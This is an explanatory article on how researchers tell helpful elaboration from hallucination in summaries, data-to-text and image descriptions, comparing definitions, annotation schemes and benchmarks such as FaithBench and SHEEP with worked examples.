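# Telling Creative Elaboration from Hallucination in Text Generated from a Source

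## What does it mean for generated text to be grounded in an input?

Grounded generation means producing text from a source, such as a document, picture or dataset, that someone gives a language model to work from. Examples include summaries of news articles, captions for photographs and written accounts of match statistics. People often read such text instead of the source, so they have little chance of noticing when the model has added something. An addition can help the reader, as when a summary spells out an abbreviation the article left unexplained, but it may mislead if it names a town the article never mentioned. Someone who asks for a story about a photograph wants the model to make things up. Researchers call most unwanted additions hallucination, but they have never quite agreed on what the term covers.

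### What each task asks a model to keep

Summarization shortens a document while keeping its information. An abstractive summary does this in new words, and its abstractiveness is how much its wording differs from the source's. No summary keeps everything, so a reader can check both its coverage, which is the share of the relevant content it mentions, and whether the source supports what it says. A summary can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, a model that copies an article's opening sentence makes no unsupported claim but may miss most of the relevant content.

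In data-to-text generation, the source is a table or a set of records. *ToTTo* (2020) pairs tables with one-sentence descriptions. Annotators started from existing sentences and deleted every phrase that the selected table cells did not support. They kept a phrase if the cells or the table's metadata stated it or logically implied it. From a sentence about a runner, for instance, they cut a clause about an earlier German under-23 title. Disagreements between annotators were often about verbs.

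A picture contains no statements, so captioning needs a further rule about what to write down, and datasets use different rules. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected more than a million captions and told writers to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details, past and future events, anything a person might be saying, and proper names. Writers for the multilingual *Crossmodal-3600* (2022) could make a reasonable assumption as long as nothing in the image contradicted it, such as calling a crowd "families" because it seemed to include both adults and children. For the *HL Dataset* (2023), researchers took 14,997 of the COCO pictures and asked people where each was taken, what the subject was doing and why, and explicitly encouraged them to rely on personal interpretation. The HL instructions therefore asked for some content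 that the COCO instructions had ruled out for the same pictures.

Tolerance for additions also varies by task. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes it as very low for summarization and data-to-text generation, and higher for open-ended conversation, where designers want the system to be engaging as well as faithful.

### One sentence and one photograph

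If the source is the sentence "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library," a model asked to report the news might write any of the following.

| Kind of continuation | Example | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "By seven votes to four, councillors decided on Tuesday to shut the library on Elm Street." | Supported: same content, new words |
| Inference | "A majority voted for closure." | Supported: follows from 7 to 4 |
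| Background | "Public libraries lend books." | Unsupported addition, true of the world |
| Guessed city | "The library is in Springfield." | Unsupported addition, true only by luck |
| Wrong count | "The vote was 6 to 5." | Contradiction |
| Flourish | "It is a heartbreaking loss for the neighborhood." | Unsupported addition, part attitude and part claim |

"Unsupported addition" is a neutral term for content that the source neither states nor implies. Most readers would accept the remark about lending books because common knowledge supports it, so it is a benign addition. Common knowledge does not support the mention of Springfield. The flourish is harder to classify because no fact could refute "heartbreaking", but the sentence implies that people in the neighborhood valued the library, and the source contains nothing about them.

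Whether an added detail is a fault also depends on the request. If the user had asked for the opening of a short story based on the vote, Springfield would be a licensed addition, an invention that the request permits. The sentence would be the same in both cases, so comparing it with the source is not enough to tell whether the city is a fault.

A photograph might show a woman with a suitcase at a bus stop. "She is waiting for a bus" stays much closer to what the picture shows than "She is leaving home for good." A COCO writer would have had to leave out any journey she was about to make, but an HL writer, asked why she is there, could hardly answer without mentioning one.

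### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world, and it can be either one without the other. Ji and colleagues adopt this distinction and note that some researchers take the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing. The distinction matters because sources contain mistakes. If a news report gives the wrong day for a council meeting, a summary that repeats that day is faithful but not factual.

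| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The council voted to close the Elm Street library." | "The council voted on Tuesday." |
| **Not faithful** | "The council voted on Monday." | "The vote was 6 to 5." |

A model that wrote "Monday" would be right about the council but would contradict its source. An editor might welcome the correction, though it would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the newspaper had printed.

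*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that researchers in different fields might judge differently. A model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct.

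### How "hallucination" came to mean so much

Ji and colleagues trace the use of "hallucination" in computing to computer vision, where researchers used it as praise for techniques that fill in plausible detail, such as sharpening a low-resolution image or restoring a missing patch. Its use for a fault in generated text began largely with machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, likewise placed hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors, and studied two prominent types, output detached from the source and output that falls into repetition. Such errors are rare when the input is clean, which, according to *Hallucinations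 in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), distinguishes translation from summarization, where hallucinated output is common.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it had any span, even one word, that the document did not support. Paraphrases and inferences did not count as hallucinations. Trained annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries from four systems and the introductory sentence written by the BBC's own journalist. All three annotators marked at least one hallucinated word in 73 to 79% of the systems' summaries, depending on the system, and in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences. Those systems are long obsolete, so their rates are no guide to current models, but the journalists' figure is still relevant. Their sentences often supplied true context that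 the article did not repeat, so this definition counts a good deal of ordinary competent writing as hallucinated.

Maynez and colleagues also divided hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse terms or ideas from the document, and extrinsic ones add material that isn't in it. One article was about Zac Goldsmith being selected as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which was an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't say he had held the office. Another system dated the election to 2016, as the journalist had. The article gives no year, so the date was an extrinsic hallucination even though it was correct.

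Ji and colleagues kept the two labels but defined them differently. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can't be confirmed or refuted from the source. If an article dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If an article discusses COVID-19 vaccines in general and the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials, the addition is extrinsic. The two sets of definitions agree on many cases, but not all. The London article doesn't rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so that claim changes from intrinsic to extrinsic. "The vote was 6 to 5" arguably changes from extrinsic to intrinsic, because it conflicts with the source even though neither number comes from it. Rates of "intrinsic hallucination" from different studies may therefore measure different things. The word "contradiction"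 avoids this problem because it refers only to conflict with the source.

The meaning of "hallucination" broadened again once people began asking language models questions without supplying a document. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. The user has supplied no source, so the model's output conflicts only with the known answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major venues between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should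 be distinguished from openly expressed uncertainty, and four said they had made this distinction in their own work.

### A proposal for one definition

Liu and colleagues first put forward their unified definition in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. They hold that every earlier definition makes the same three choices, usually without stating them. There is a reference world *W*, the standard of truth, which could be a document, a database or the real world. There is a view *V*, the part of that world that the model can see. And there is a conflict policy *P*, which settles what wins when sources of information disagree. An evaluator splits an output *y* into a set of separate claims *C(y)* and assigns each claim *c* a value, given the input *x*:

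*T*(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The output hallucinates if at least one claim in *C(y)* is false. In their worked example, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. The summary gives the same revenue figure but states that the company exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its performance. Judged only against the article, the revenue figure is true and the other two claims are false, so the summary hallucinates.

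Under this scheme, the two researchers in the Holmes case have chosen different reference worlds, and stating their choices settles the disagreement. The scheme also explains how a model could improve on tests of summary faithfulness while getting worse on tests of factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that a shared definition is unnecessary because each task already has its own measures and remedies. They concede that splitting text into claims and ranking conflicting sources remain matters of judgment.

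The definition fits unsupported additions less well. In the library example, "the vote was 6 to 5" is false, but "the library is in Springfield" is unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. The guessed city is therefore not a hallucination, although it clearly is one under the 2020 summarization definition. In the revenue example, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the article is a complete description of the events. If completeness means that anything absent is false, Springfield becomes a hallucination, but so would the correct city. Elsewhere they treat an unstated detail, the population of a fictional country, as unknown. The definition handles contradictions well, but most of the hard cases about additions come out as "unknown", and it doesn't settle those.

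### Confabulation

Some writers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for a patient's false memory produced without intent to deceive, partly because it does not suggest that a model perceives anything. But its meaning varies at least as much as that of "hallucination", the word it was meant to replace.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as the general term for erroneous or false content that a system presents confidently, including output that diverges from the prompt or other input. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, when asked for the target of a cancer drug, sometimes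 names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong.

Kim and colleagues, whose paper also has Yarin Gal as an author, use "confabulation" to mean nearly the reverse, a confident error that survives every rewording of the question and every sampling setting. They call an error that some rewording or setting corrects a "semantic illusion", which would include a wrong answer about the cancer drug. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, treat confabulation as an impulse to build a coherent story out of incomplete information, which they consider potentially valuable.

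From here on, confabulation means an unlicensed invention presented as if it came from the source. If the source doesn't say which city the library is in, a model that names one in a news summary is confabulating, whether it writes Springfield every time or switches between Springfield and Dayton. A correct guess also counts, because the reader would wrongly believe that the source named the city.

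### Variety and creativity

Ten summaries of the council sentence from the same model may differ in two ways. Diversity of wording is variation in how they express the same claims, such as using "shut" for "close" or putting the vote before the date. Diversity of claims is variation in what they assert. A count of differing words picks up both. Farquhar and colleagues address this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings spread.

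People caption the same image very differently. Chen and colleagues compared one person's caption of an image with five other people's captions, using a measure of shared word sequences up to four words long. The average score was 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the gap came from people wording the same thing differently, but they also chose different things to mention. They nearly always wrote "elephant" if the picture contained one, but used words like "bright" inconsistently. Diversity of claims can therefore come from selection alone. One summary of the council sentence might give the vote count and another the day, and both would be faithful. If one said Springfield and the other Dayton, that would also be diversity of claims, but at least one summary would be unfaithful.

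Creativity here means novelty that also fits the task. The headline "Elm Street library loses, 7–4" borrows the form of a sports result without adding information to the source. A summary in which the council turns the library into a spaceport is more novel but useless as news, though it might work in a comic story. Alansari and Luqman treat creativity as deliberate and hallucination as something neither the designer nor the user intends. They acknowledge that the boundary is unclear, since people sometimes value hallucinated output in creative writing. It is usually easier to establish what the user asked for than to infer intention from a finished text, which is a practical reason to distinguish the two by whether the request permits the added content.

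Preference tuning further trains a model on judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then use its scores instead of human judges to train the main model.

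## When is an addition to a summary helpful and when is it an error?

In the BBC study, Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in the journalists' summaries about as often as in the machines'. But the journalists misrepresented the article (intrinsic hallucination) in only 7.4% of their sentences, compared with 17 to 20% for the machines. Most of what the journalists added was new material, which appeared in 73.1% of their sentences.

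Journalists could put a full name or a place in the opening sentence of an article and not repeat it below. The XSum dataset separates that sentence from the article and treats it as a summary of the remaining text. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. They checked the machines' additions using Wikipedia and Google, and found over 90% of the extrinsic ones wrong. Annotators judged each summary as a whole, so a summary that added a correct date was still marked wrong if it also invented a name.

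### What doctors know and models don't

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen et al., 2024) examines summaries that tell hospital patients what happened to them and what to do next. The source was one section of the hospital record, a doctor's account of the stay. Two sixth-year medical students marked every span that this account contradicted or did not support. They marked 286 spans in 100 summaries by doctors and 114 in 100 summaries by language models. Only 15 of the spans in the doctors' summaries and 7 in the models' contradicted the account.

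These totals don't show that the models were more reliable than the doctors. The students saw only one section of each record, but a doctor may have read something in another section, known something that nobody wrote down, or changed the treatment just before the patient went home. The doctors' summaries also covered 100 hospital stays, while the models' covered only 20, with five versions of each. Labelling was difficult too, and both students independently found only a little over half of the spans in the final count.

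The doctors' extra knowledge becomes a problem when a model learns from their summaries. Hegselmann and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 100 of them, and it produced 2.60 marked spans per summary. When they removed the marked spans from the examples before training, the figure fell to 1.55, and the model left out no more key facts than before. GPT-4, given no examples, produced 0.45. Llama 2 had apparently learned to add details as the doctors did, but without their knowledge of the patients.

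### Additions that turn out to be true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked individual names, dates and numbers instead of whole sentences. They extracted 2,838 such items from 800 summaries that BART, then a leading summarization model, generated from XSum articles. The article supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were unsupported but true, and 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 55 misused something from the article.

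One article referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Few readers would object to the added details, and some would need them to identify him. Another summary called a café Waverley, a name that was not in the article and was wrong.

About half of BART's unsupported items were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that under a tenth of extrinsic additions were. BART was a newer model, but the rate also depends on what is counted. For example, "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid" for the 2016 mayoral election has the right year but the wrong name. The year counts as a true addition only if each item is judged separately.

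Cao and colleagues also tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. For each item *e*, they calculated two probabilities, where *c* is the rest of the summary and *S* is the article:

*p*(prior) = *P*(*e* | *c*) and *p*(posterior) = *P*(*e* | *c*, *S*)

False items tended to be improbable with or without the article. Supported items and true additions tended to become probable once the model was given the article, even though the article did not contain the true additions. For example, a mention of "Mr Juncker" and a debate about asylum seekers are enough to suggest "Jean-Claude". A classifier using these probabilities, plus a check for whether the item appeared in the article, found 85% of the true additions, but about four in ten of the items it labeled as true additions were not.

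The researchers then trained a summarizer with a penalty for items that the classifier labeled false. The share of items classed as factual rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share classed as true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. The summaries stayed about as abstractive as before. The same classifier supplied both the penalty and these scores, so the real gains may be smaller, but two separate faithfulness measures also improved slightly.

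### Guesses from circumstance

Some additions are inferences from the source. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives the example of a conversation in which Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Neither of them says so, although Johnny is at kindergarten and they take turns picking him up.

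Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference. They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Parents, for example, do not tell each other whose son Johnny is. A summary for an outsider might reasonably include what the speakers left out.

But such guesses can easily be wrong. In another conversation, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The word alone doesn't support this, since Greg also calls Betsy "honey" and she is clearly not his daughter.

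The study compared GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller model, with older systems trained specifically to summarize, such as BART. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, but only 1% of BART's. Ferracane and colleagues consider many of these inferences reasonable in casual conversation, and argue that their importance depends on the setting. A summary that infers diabetes from a doctor and patient's discussion of blood sugar could do much more harm than one that guesses that two people are related.

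*LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, is stricter about family relationships. It accepts "reasonable inference" and a softened tone but lists fabricated kinship as a hallucination. An annotator could arguably put "their son" under either rule, depending on whether they think the model inferred the relationship or made it up.

### FaithBench and its middle labels

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to build this kind of disagreement into the labels. Their benchmark contains 660 summaries that ten models wrote from 66 passages. Annotators marked each suspicious span with one of three labels, and a summary with no marked spans counted as consistent.

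| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination; people may differ | "2 hours 45 minutes" becomes "almost 3 hours" |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but knowledge, common sense or reasoning backs it and a reader would accept or welcome it | The passage names the director of *Finding Dory*, and the summary calls it a film |
| Unwanted | A clear hallucination that is not benign | "I ordered a pizza from downstairs" becomes "The pizza is yummy" |

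The unwanted label covers contradictions, as well as additions that are not supported by the source, inferable from it or factual. Bao and colleagues did not apply this definition consistently. One passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries by 22 February 2020. A summary described them as cases of "the disease", which the benchmark labels unwanted because the passage never mentions a disease. The addition was true and seems no worse than calling *Finding Dory* a film.

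Studies also disagree about identical additions. Bao and colleagues give "Joe Biden" for "President Biden" as an example of a benign addition. The dialogue study classified changing "Biden" to "Joe Biden" as a world-knowledge error.

FaithBench contains only hard cases. Bao and colleagues ran several automatic detectors over a larger collection and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed passages that were garbled or required knowledge of European sports. The summarizing models therefore hallucinated much more often than they would on ordinary documents, and even the best detectors did only slightly better than chance.

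Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator's verdict on a summary was the worst label they gave to any span in it.

- For the consistent and unwanted labels alone, alpha was 0.748.
- With benign summaries included and counted as consistent, it was 0.679.
- With questionable as a third category, it fell to 0.58.

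None of the three calculations uses benign as a separate category, so they don't measure how well people can tell a benign summary from a consistent one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on both middle labels is low. Annotators had also discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha could be as low as 0.

### Replacing "benign" with a stricter test

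Low agreement might mean that opinion is truly divided or that the labels are vague. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, attribute it to vague labels. They reused many of the FaithBench passages, added summaries by newer models, and replaced "benign" with "out-dependent". A summary sentence is out-dependent when the document alone does not imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do. A sentence is fabricated when even the two together do not imply it and the document does not contradict it.

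One article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and says he collected his sixth in 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would probably regard that as a paraphrase, since the winner receives a green jacket, but a reader who didn't know the custom would find no mention in the article of his winning the Masters. Under the new scheme, the summary's sentence is out-dependent for both readers.

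People often fail to notice that they are using outside knowledge. All the FaithBench annotators accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage said only that it was the prize's 46th year. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also found some wrong labels in FaithBench, and its automatic judge usually rated benign summaries as consistent.

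However, the stricter definition leaves out whether a reader would accept or welcome the addition, which is what "benign" meant. An out-dependent sentence needs only outside support, so an irrelevant fact about golf would qualify as easily as the explanation of the jacket.

Ding and colleagues classified 2,044 sentences and found that about 9% were out-dependent, meaning that they relied on outside knowledge. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% fell into the uncertain classes, mostly as out-dependent. Its error rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on how one treats outside knowledge. The prompt told the models to use only the passage, so even helpful additions violated the instructions.

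### How the rule changes the ranking

The same choice affects comparisons between models. Bao and colleagues calculated each model's hallucination rate in three ways, counting only summaries with unwanted content, then adding those with questionable content, and then those with benign content. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind current ones, so the table is useful mainly for showing how the ranking changes. It lists five of the ten models, with the percentage of summaries affected and each model's rank among all ten.

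| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (tied 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (tied 7th) |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% (7th) | 73.8% (7th) | 78.7% (5th) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% (9th) | 75.4% (8th) | 83.6% (tied 7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth best when only unwanted content was counted, but tied for seventh when benign additions were included. In about 21% of its summaries, the worst thing the annotators found was a benign addition. On the broadest count, it tied with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that produced unwanted content far more often. When Ding and colleagues relabelled summaries from the same collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences of any model they tested, at 3%.

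Neither ranking is wrong. Someone choosing a model to summarize witness statements might want the broadest count, because even a helpful addition would be out of place there. For a newsletter, the count of unwanted content is probably more useful. Automatic judges of question answering have the same difficulty. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), deleting the elaboration from answers that people had approved eliminated 45 of 73 false alarms.

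### If an addition is true, is it harmless?

Maynez and colleagues argue that additions are acceptable if they improve a summary and keep it factual, given the document and relevant background knowledge. On this view, an addition that leaves the reader with a true belief does no harm. They mention sports reports, which are more engaging when the writer understands the game, and summaries for a particular audience. Cao and colleagues make a similar case with Juncker's title.

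A true addition to a summary can still mislead, because readers usually assume that every sentence comes from the source. Suppose a witness describes a crash, and the summary adds that the junction has a record of accidents. Even if that is true, an insurer who needs to know what the witness said would think the witness had mentioned it, and might give the witness's account of the road more weight.

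A true statement in a summary can imply something false about the source, as an example from FaithBench shows. The passage described the drummer of Rage Against the Machine and then, separately, a German heavy metal band called Rage. Mistral-7B's summary correctly stated that Rage Against the Machine is American, but presented this as a correction of the passage, which had not called that band German.

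Readers also can't tell which additions are true. The summaries present "Jean-Claude" and "Waverley" with equal confidence, and only about half of BART's unsupported items were true. True additions can also go out of date. Cao and colleagues traced many of them to the summarizer's training articles, and a system that learned Juncker's title from those articles could keep using it after he left office in 2019.

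Being true is therefore not enough to make an addition acceptable, but a ban on all additions would remove Juncker's title along with the café's invented name. It helps to ask what the addition does. Some additions explain or identify something the source mentions, such as a green jacket or a politician. Readers could look these up themselves, and they seldom care whether the explanation came from the source. Other additions report a further fact about the case, such as the café's name or whether the pizza tasted good, and readers depend on the source for those facts.

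This test matches the labels on most of the FaithBench examples, though not the "disease" label. It also doesn't settle some cases. One passage gives figures for in-state, minority and international students at the University of Mississippi, and the summary says the student body is diverse. The annotators' guide classes that addition as benign, but it judges the university as much as it explains the figures.

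### A news digest, a patient leaflet and a plain-language explanation

People read a news digest to learn what happened and, often, what a particular outlet reported. They may not know who Mr Juncker is, so adding a title or a first name helps. Adding a guessed location, date or motive is an error, because readers will take it for reporting. Most such mistakes are easy to correct by checking the article.

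A patient leaflet requires much more caution. Hegselmann and colleagues allowed general medical advice that was not in the record, such as telling patients to take their medications as prescribed, but not unsupported facts about the individual patient. In one test on an invented case, the Llama 2 model trained on the doctors' original summaries generated an instruction to increase the diabetes drug metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose the record did not support. This model and the one trained on cleaned summaries both generated incorrect advice to continue antibiotics at home.

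Hegselmann and colleagues say that such additions can pass for reasonable advice and are common in real patient summaries. That makes them more dangerous, since neither a patient nor a hurried doctor is likely to question them. Outside knowledge doesn't help much in catching them, because a textbook can confirm that 1,000 mg is an ordinary dose of metformin but not that this patient should take it.

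A plain-language explanation of research has to add something, because the paper assumes knowledge the reader lacks. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of its five datasets consists of research papers and summaries for the general public. When automatic tools checked claims only against the papers, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models' scored between 0.724 and 0.752. On the other four datasets, the human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' average.

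When the tools could also search the web, the human score on the research papers recovered to about its level elsewhere. The human writers had evidently added accurate background that the first check counted as unsupported. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also argue that people tend to add context on purpose while models tend to fabricate. The scores suggest that the human additions were accurate, but they aren't evidence of why people made them.

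The instructions also differed between tasks. The prompt for the research papers invited the models to explain technical terms, while the other four prompts forbade information from outside the source. Explaining a term was therefore allowed in one task but broke the instructions in the others.

Readers differ in how much explanation helps them. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with about 200 people, using summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest version. More knowledgeable readers gained nothing from it and skipped more of it, most often the part about the study's limitations.

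In the first two experiments, the simplest summaries left out details. In the third, they explained the details, which made them longer. They still helped newcomers, but not people who already knew the subject. August and colleagues measured how people experienced the text, so their results support explaining details to newcomers but do not show that a model's explanations will be correct.

Some evidence suggests that simplifying a summary leads to more unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries for different audiences on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the worst problem overall, and slightly worse in the versions for patients. This is only a hint, since the difference was small and there was only one annotator, but it is plausible because a writer who replaces a technical term with an explanation has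 more chances to say something the trial did not find.

### The library again

Suppose a model has to turn the sentence about the council's 7–4 vote into a news item, a notice for library users, or an explanation for someone new to local government.

| Addition | News item | Notice to library users | Explanation for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A council is an elected body that makes local decisions." | Harmless but unnecessary | Harmless but unnecessary | Helpful |
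| "Please return borrowed books on time." | Out of place | Acceptable general advice | Out of place |
| "Return all books by Friday." | Error | Error that readers may act on | Error |
| "The council wanted to save money." | Error | Error | Error |

In the library example, the invented deadline is the same kind of addition as the metformin dose. The motive of saving money is a circumstantial inference, and a fairly good one, since councils often close libraries for that reason. But the source sentence gives no motive, and a reader of the summary would assume that the council or the reporter had given one. "The council narrowly voted for closure" is closer to FaithBench's "questionable" label, because people could disagree about whether 7 to 4 is narrow.

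Whether adding the city's name is helpful or an error depends on who adds it. A reporter at the local paper who wrote "Springfield" would, much like the BBC journalists, be drawing on knowledge from outside the text and could take responsibility for it. A model that has only the sentence about the vote would be guessing the name.

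## How far may an image description go beyond what the picture shows?

A photograph, unlike a document, contains no statements, so whoever describes it must choose how much detail to give. They often also have to infer where the scene is, how the people are related, what they feel and what they are trying to do. A photograph of a woman with a suitcase at a bus stop could be described as showing "a woman," "a traveler" or "a woman leaving town," with each description assuming a little more than the last.

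People who describe images infer things the pictures don't show, even when their instructions forbid speculation. Flickr30K is a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each described by five online workers. Its creators assumed that the descriptions contained only what the pictures showed, but van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, found many that went further. In one photograph, a young woman and a bald man with crossed arms look at each other. One worker wrote roughly that, but another wrote that she was "being scolded by her boss," and a third that a manager was discussing an employee's job performance.

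Van Miltenburg sorted such guesses into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. For example, describers assumed that older people near children were their parents, and that people sitting in a gym were spectators at a game. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same kind of guessing in Dutch and German. For one picture, workers in English, Dutch and German all suggested that a woman was a grandmother. Describers may share a stereotype, so their agreement is weak evidence that a picture supports a claim.

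The choice of which true details to mention can also mislead. Van Miltenburg went through the Flickr30K pictures whose descriptions include the word "baby." The workers who wrote the descriptions mentioned race or ethnicity for 5 of 504 white babies, 3 of 66 Asian babies and 4 of 36 black babies. The counts are small, but they suggest that workers treated white as the default. Each description could be faithful to its picture, so checking claims one by one would miss the pattern.

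In a later paper, *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, van Miltenburg (2020) attributes much of the speculation to the task. It is hard to describe a picture without interpreting it, and the workers did not know who would read their descriptions or why. Some who wrote in German used online forums to discuss what the descriptions might be for.

### Paris, Thailand and a lost job

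Annotators checking image descriptions for hallucinations need a rule for inferences. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) set out such rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* for SHEEP, a benchmark they released in August 2026. They define hallucination as content that the picture contradicts or does not support, including anything more specific than the picture justifies. Their guidelines give these examples.

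| Statement | What the picture shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a street in Paris." | The Eiffel Tower in the background | Acceptable |
| "This is a beach in Thailand." | A tropical beach that could be anywhere | Error |
| "The man is a teacher." | No clear sign of his job, such as a class in front of him | Error |
| "This restaurant serves Mexican food." | No recognizable food or other sign of the cuisine | Error |
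| "He looks sad because he lost his job." | A sad expression, a termination notice and a box of office belongings | Acceptable |

These rules allow outside knowledge if something visible calls for it. Inferring Paris from the Eiffel Tower, for example, requires knowing where the tower stands. Ding and colleagues put a very similar inference, from a golfer's green jacket to a Masters win, in a separate "out-dependent" class, so the same kind of inference is acceptable in one benchmark and uncertain in another. A visible clue also doesn't make the inference certain, since Las Vegas has a half-size Eiffel Tower. The beach may really be in Thailand, but the picture of it leaves open far more alternatives than the picture of the tower does.

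*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) distinguishes concepts that no picture can show, such as occupation or mood, from concepts that are too specific and from things that could be seen but are not in the picture. Only the last group counts as hallucination, so calling someone a "teacher" would be a different kind of fault from mentioning a dog that isn't there, whereas SHEEP treats both as hallucinations.

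Hedged claims are harder to judge. Under the SHEEP guidelines, annotators leave phrases such as "it might be" unmarked and judge the claim that follows. Elsewhere in the paper, Mickus and colleagues write that expressions of uncertainty should not count as hallucinations because they are desirable. The two instructions are compatible if only the hedging words are exempt. An annotator could then mark "Thailand" in "this might be Thailand," even though the picture could show Thailand.

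This treats a cautious model much like an overconfident one, and Kim and colleagues found that nearly all the researchers they surveyed wanted to distinguish openly expressed uncertainty from hallucination. But if a hedge excused everything, a model could add "possibly" to anything it invented. *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (2022), a dataset of inferences from pictures, neither rejects nor excuses all guesses, but records each inference with the visual clue behind it and a confidence rating. A describer could similarly write "a beach with palm trees, possibly in Southeast Asia," which lets the reader see how little evidence supports the guess.

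### How well people applied the rules

SHEEP contains 20,000 answers to questions about pictures, divided equally between Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models produced 18,400 of them. Mickus and colleagues picked half of these at random and selected the rest using error labels predicted by one of the five, Google's open model Gemma 3, to get a wider range of errors. People wrote 400 more answers, each with one deliberate mistake, and the team translated and corrected these to make 1,600. The aim was a benchmark that would stay useful after the models that supplied its errors became outdated. Many of the pictures and questions were chosen to provoke errors, such as pictures of three-legged cats and questions with false premises, so the error rates are a poor guide to those in ordinary captions.

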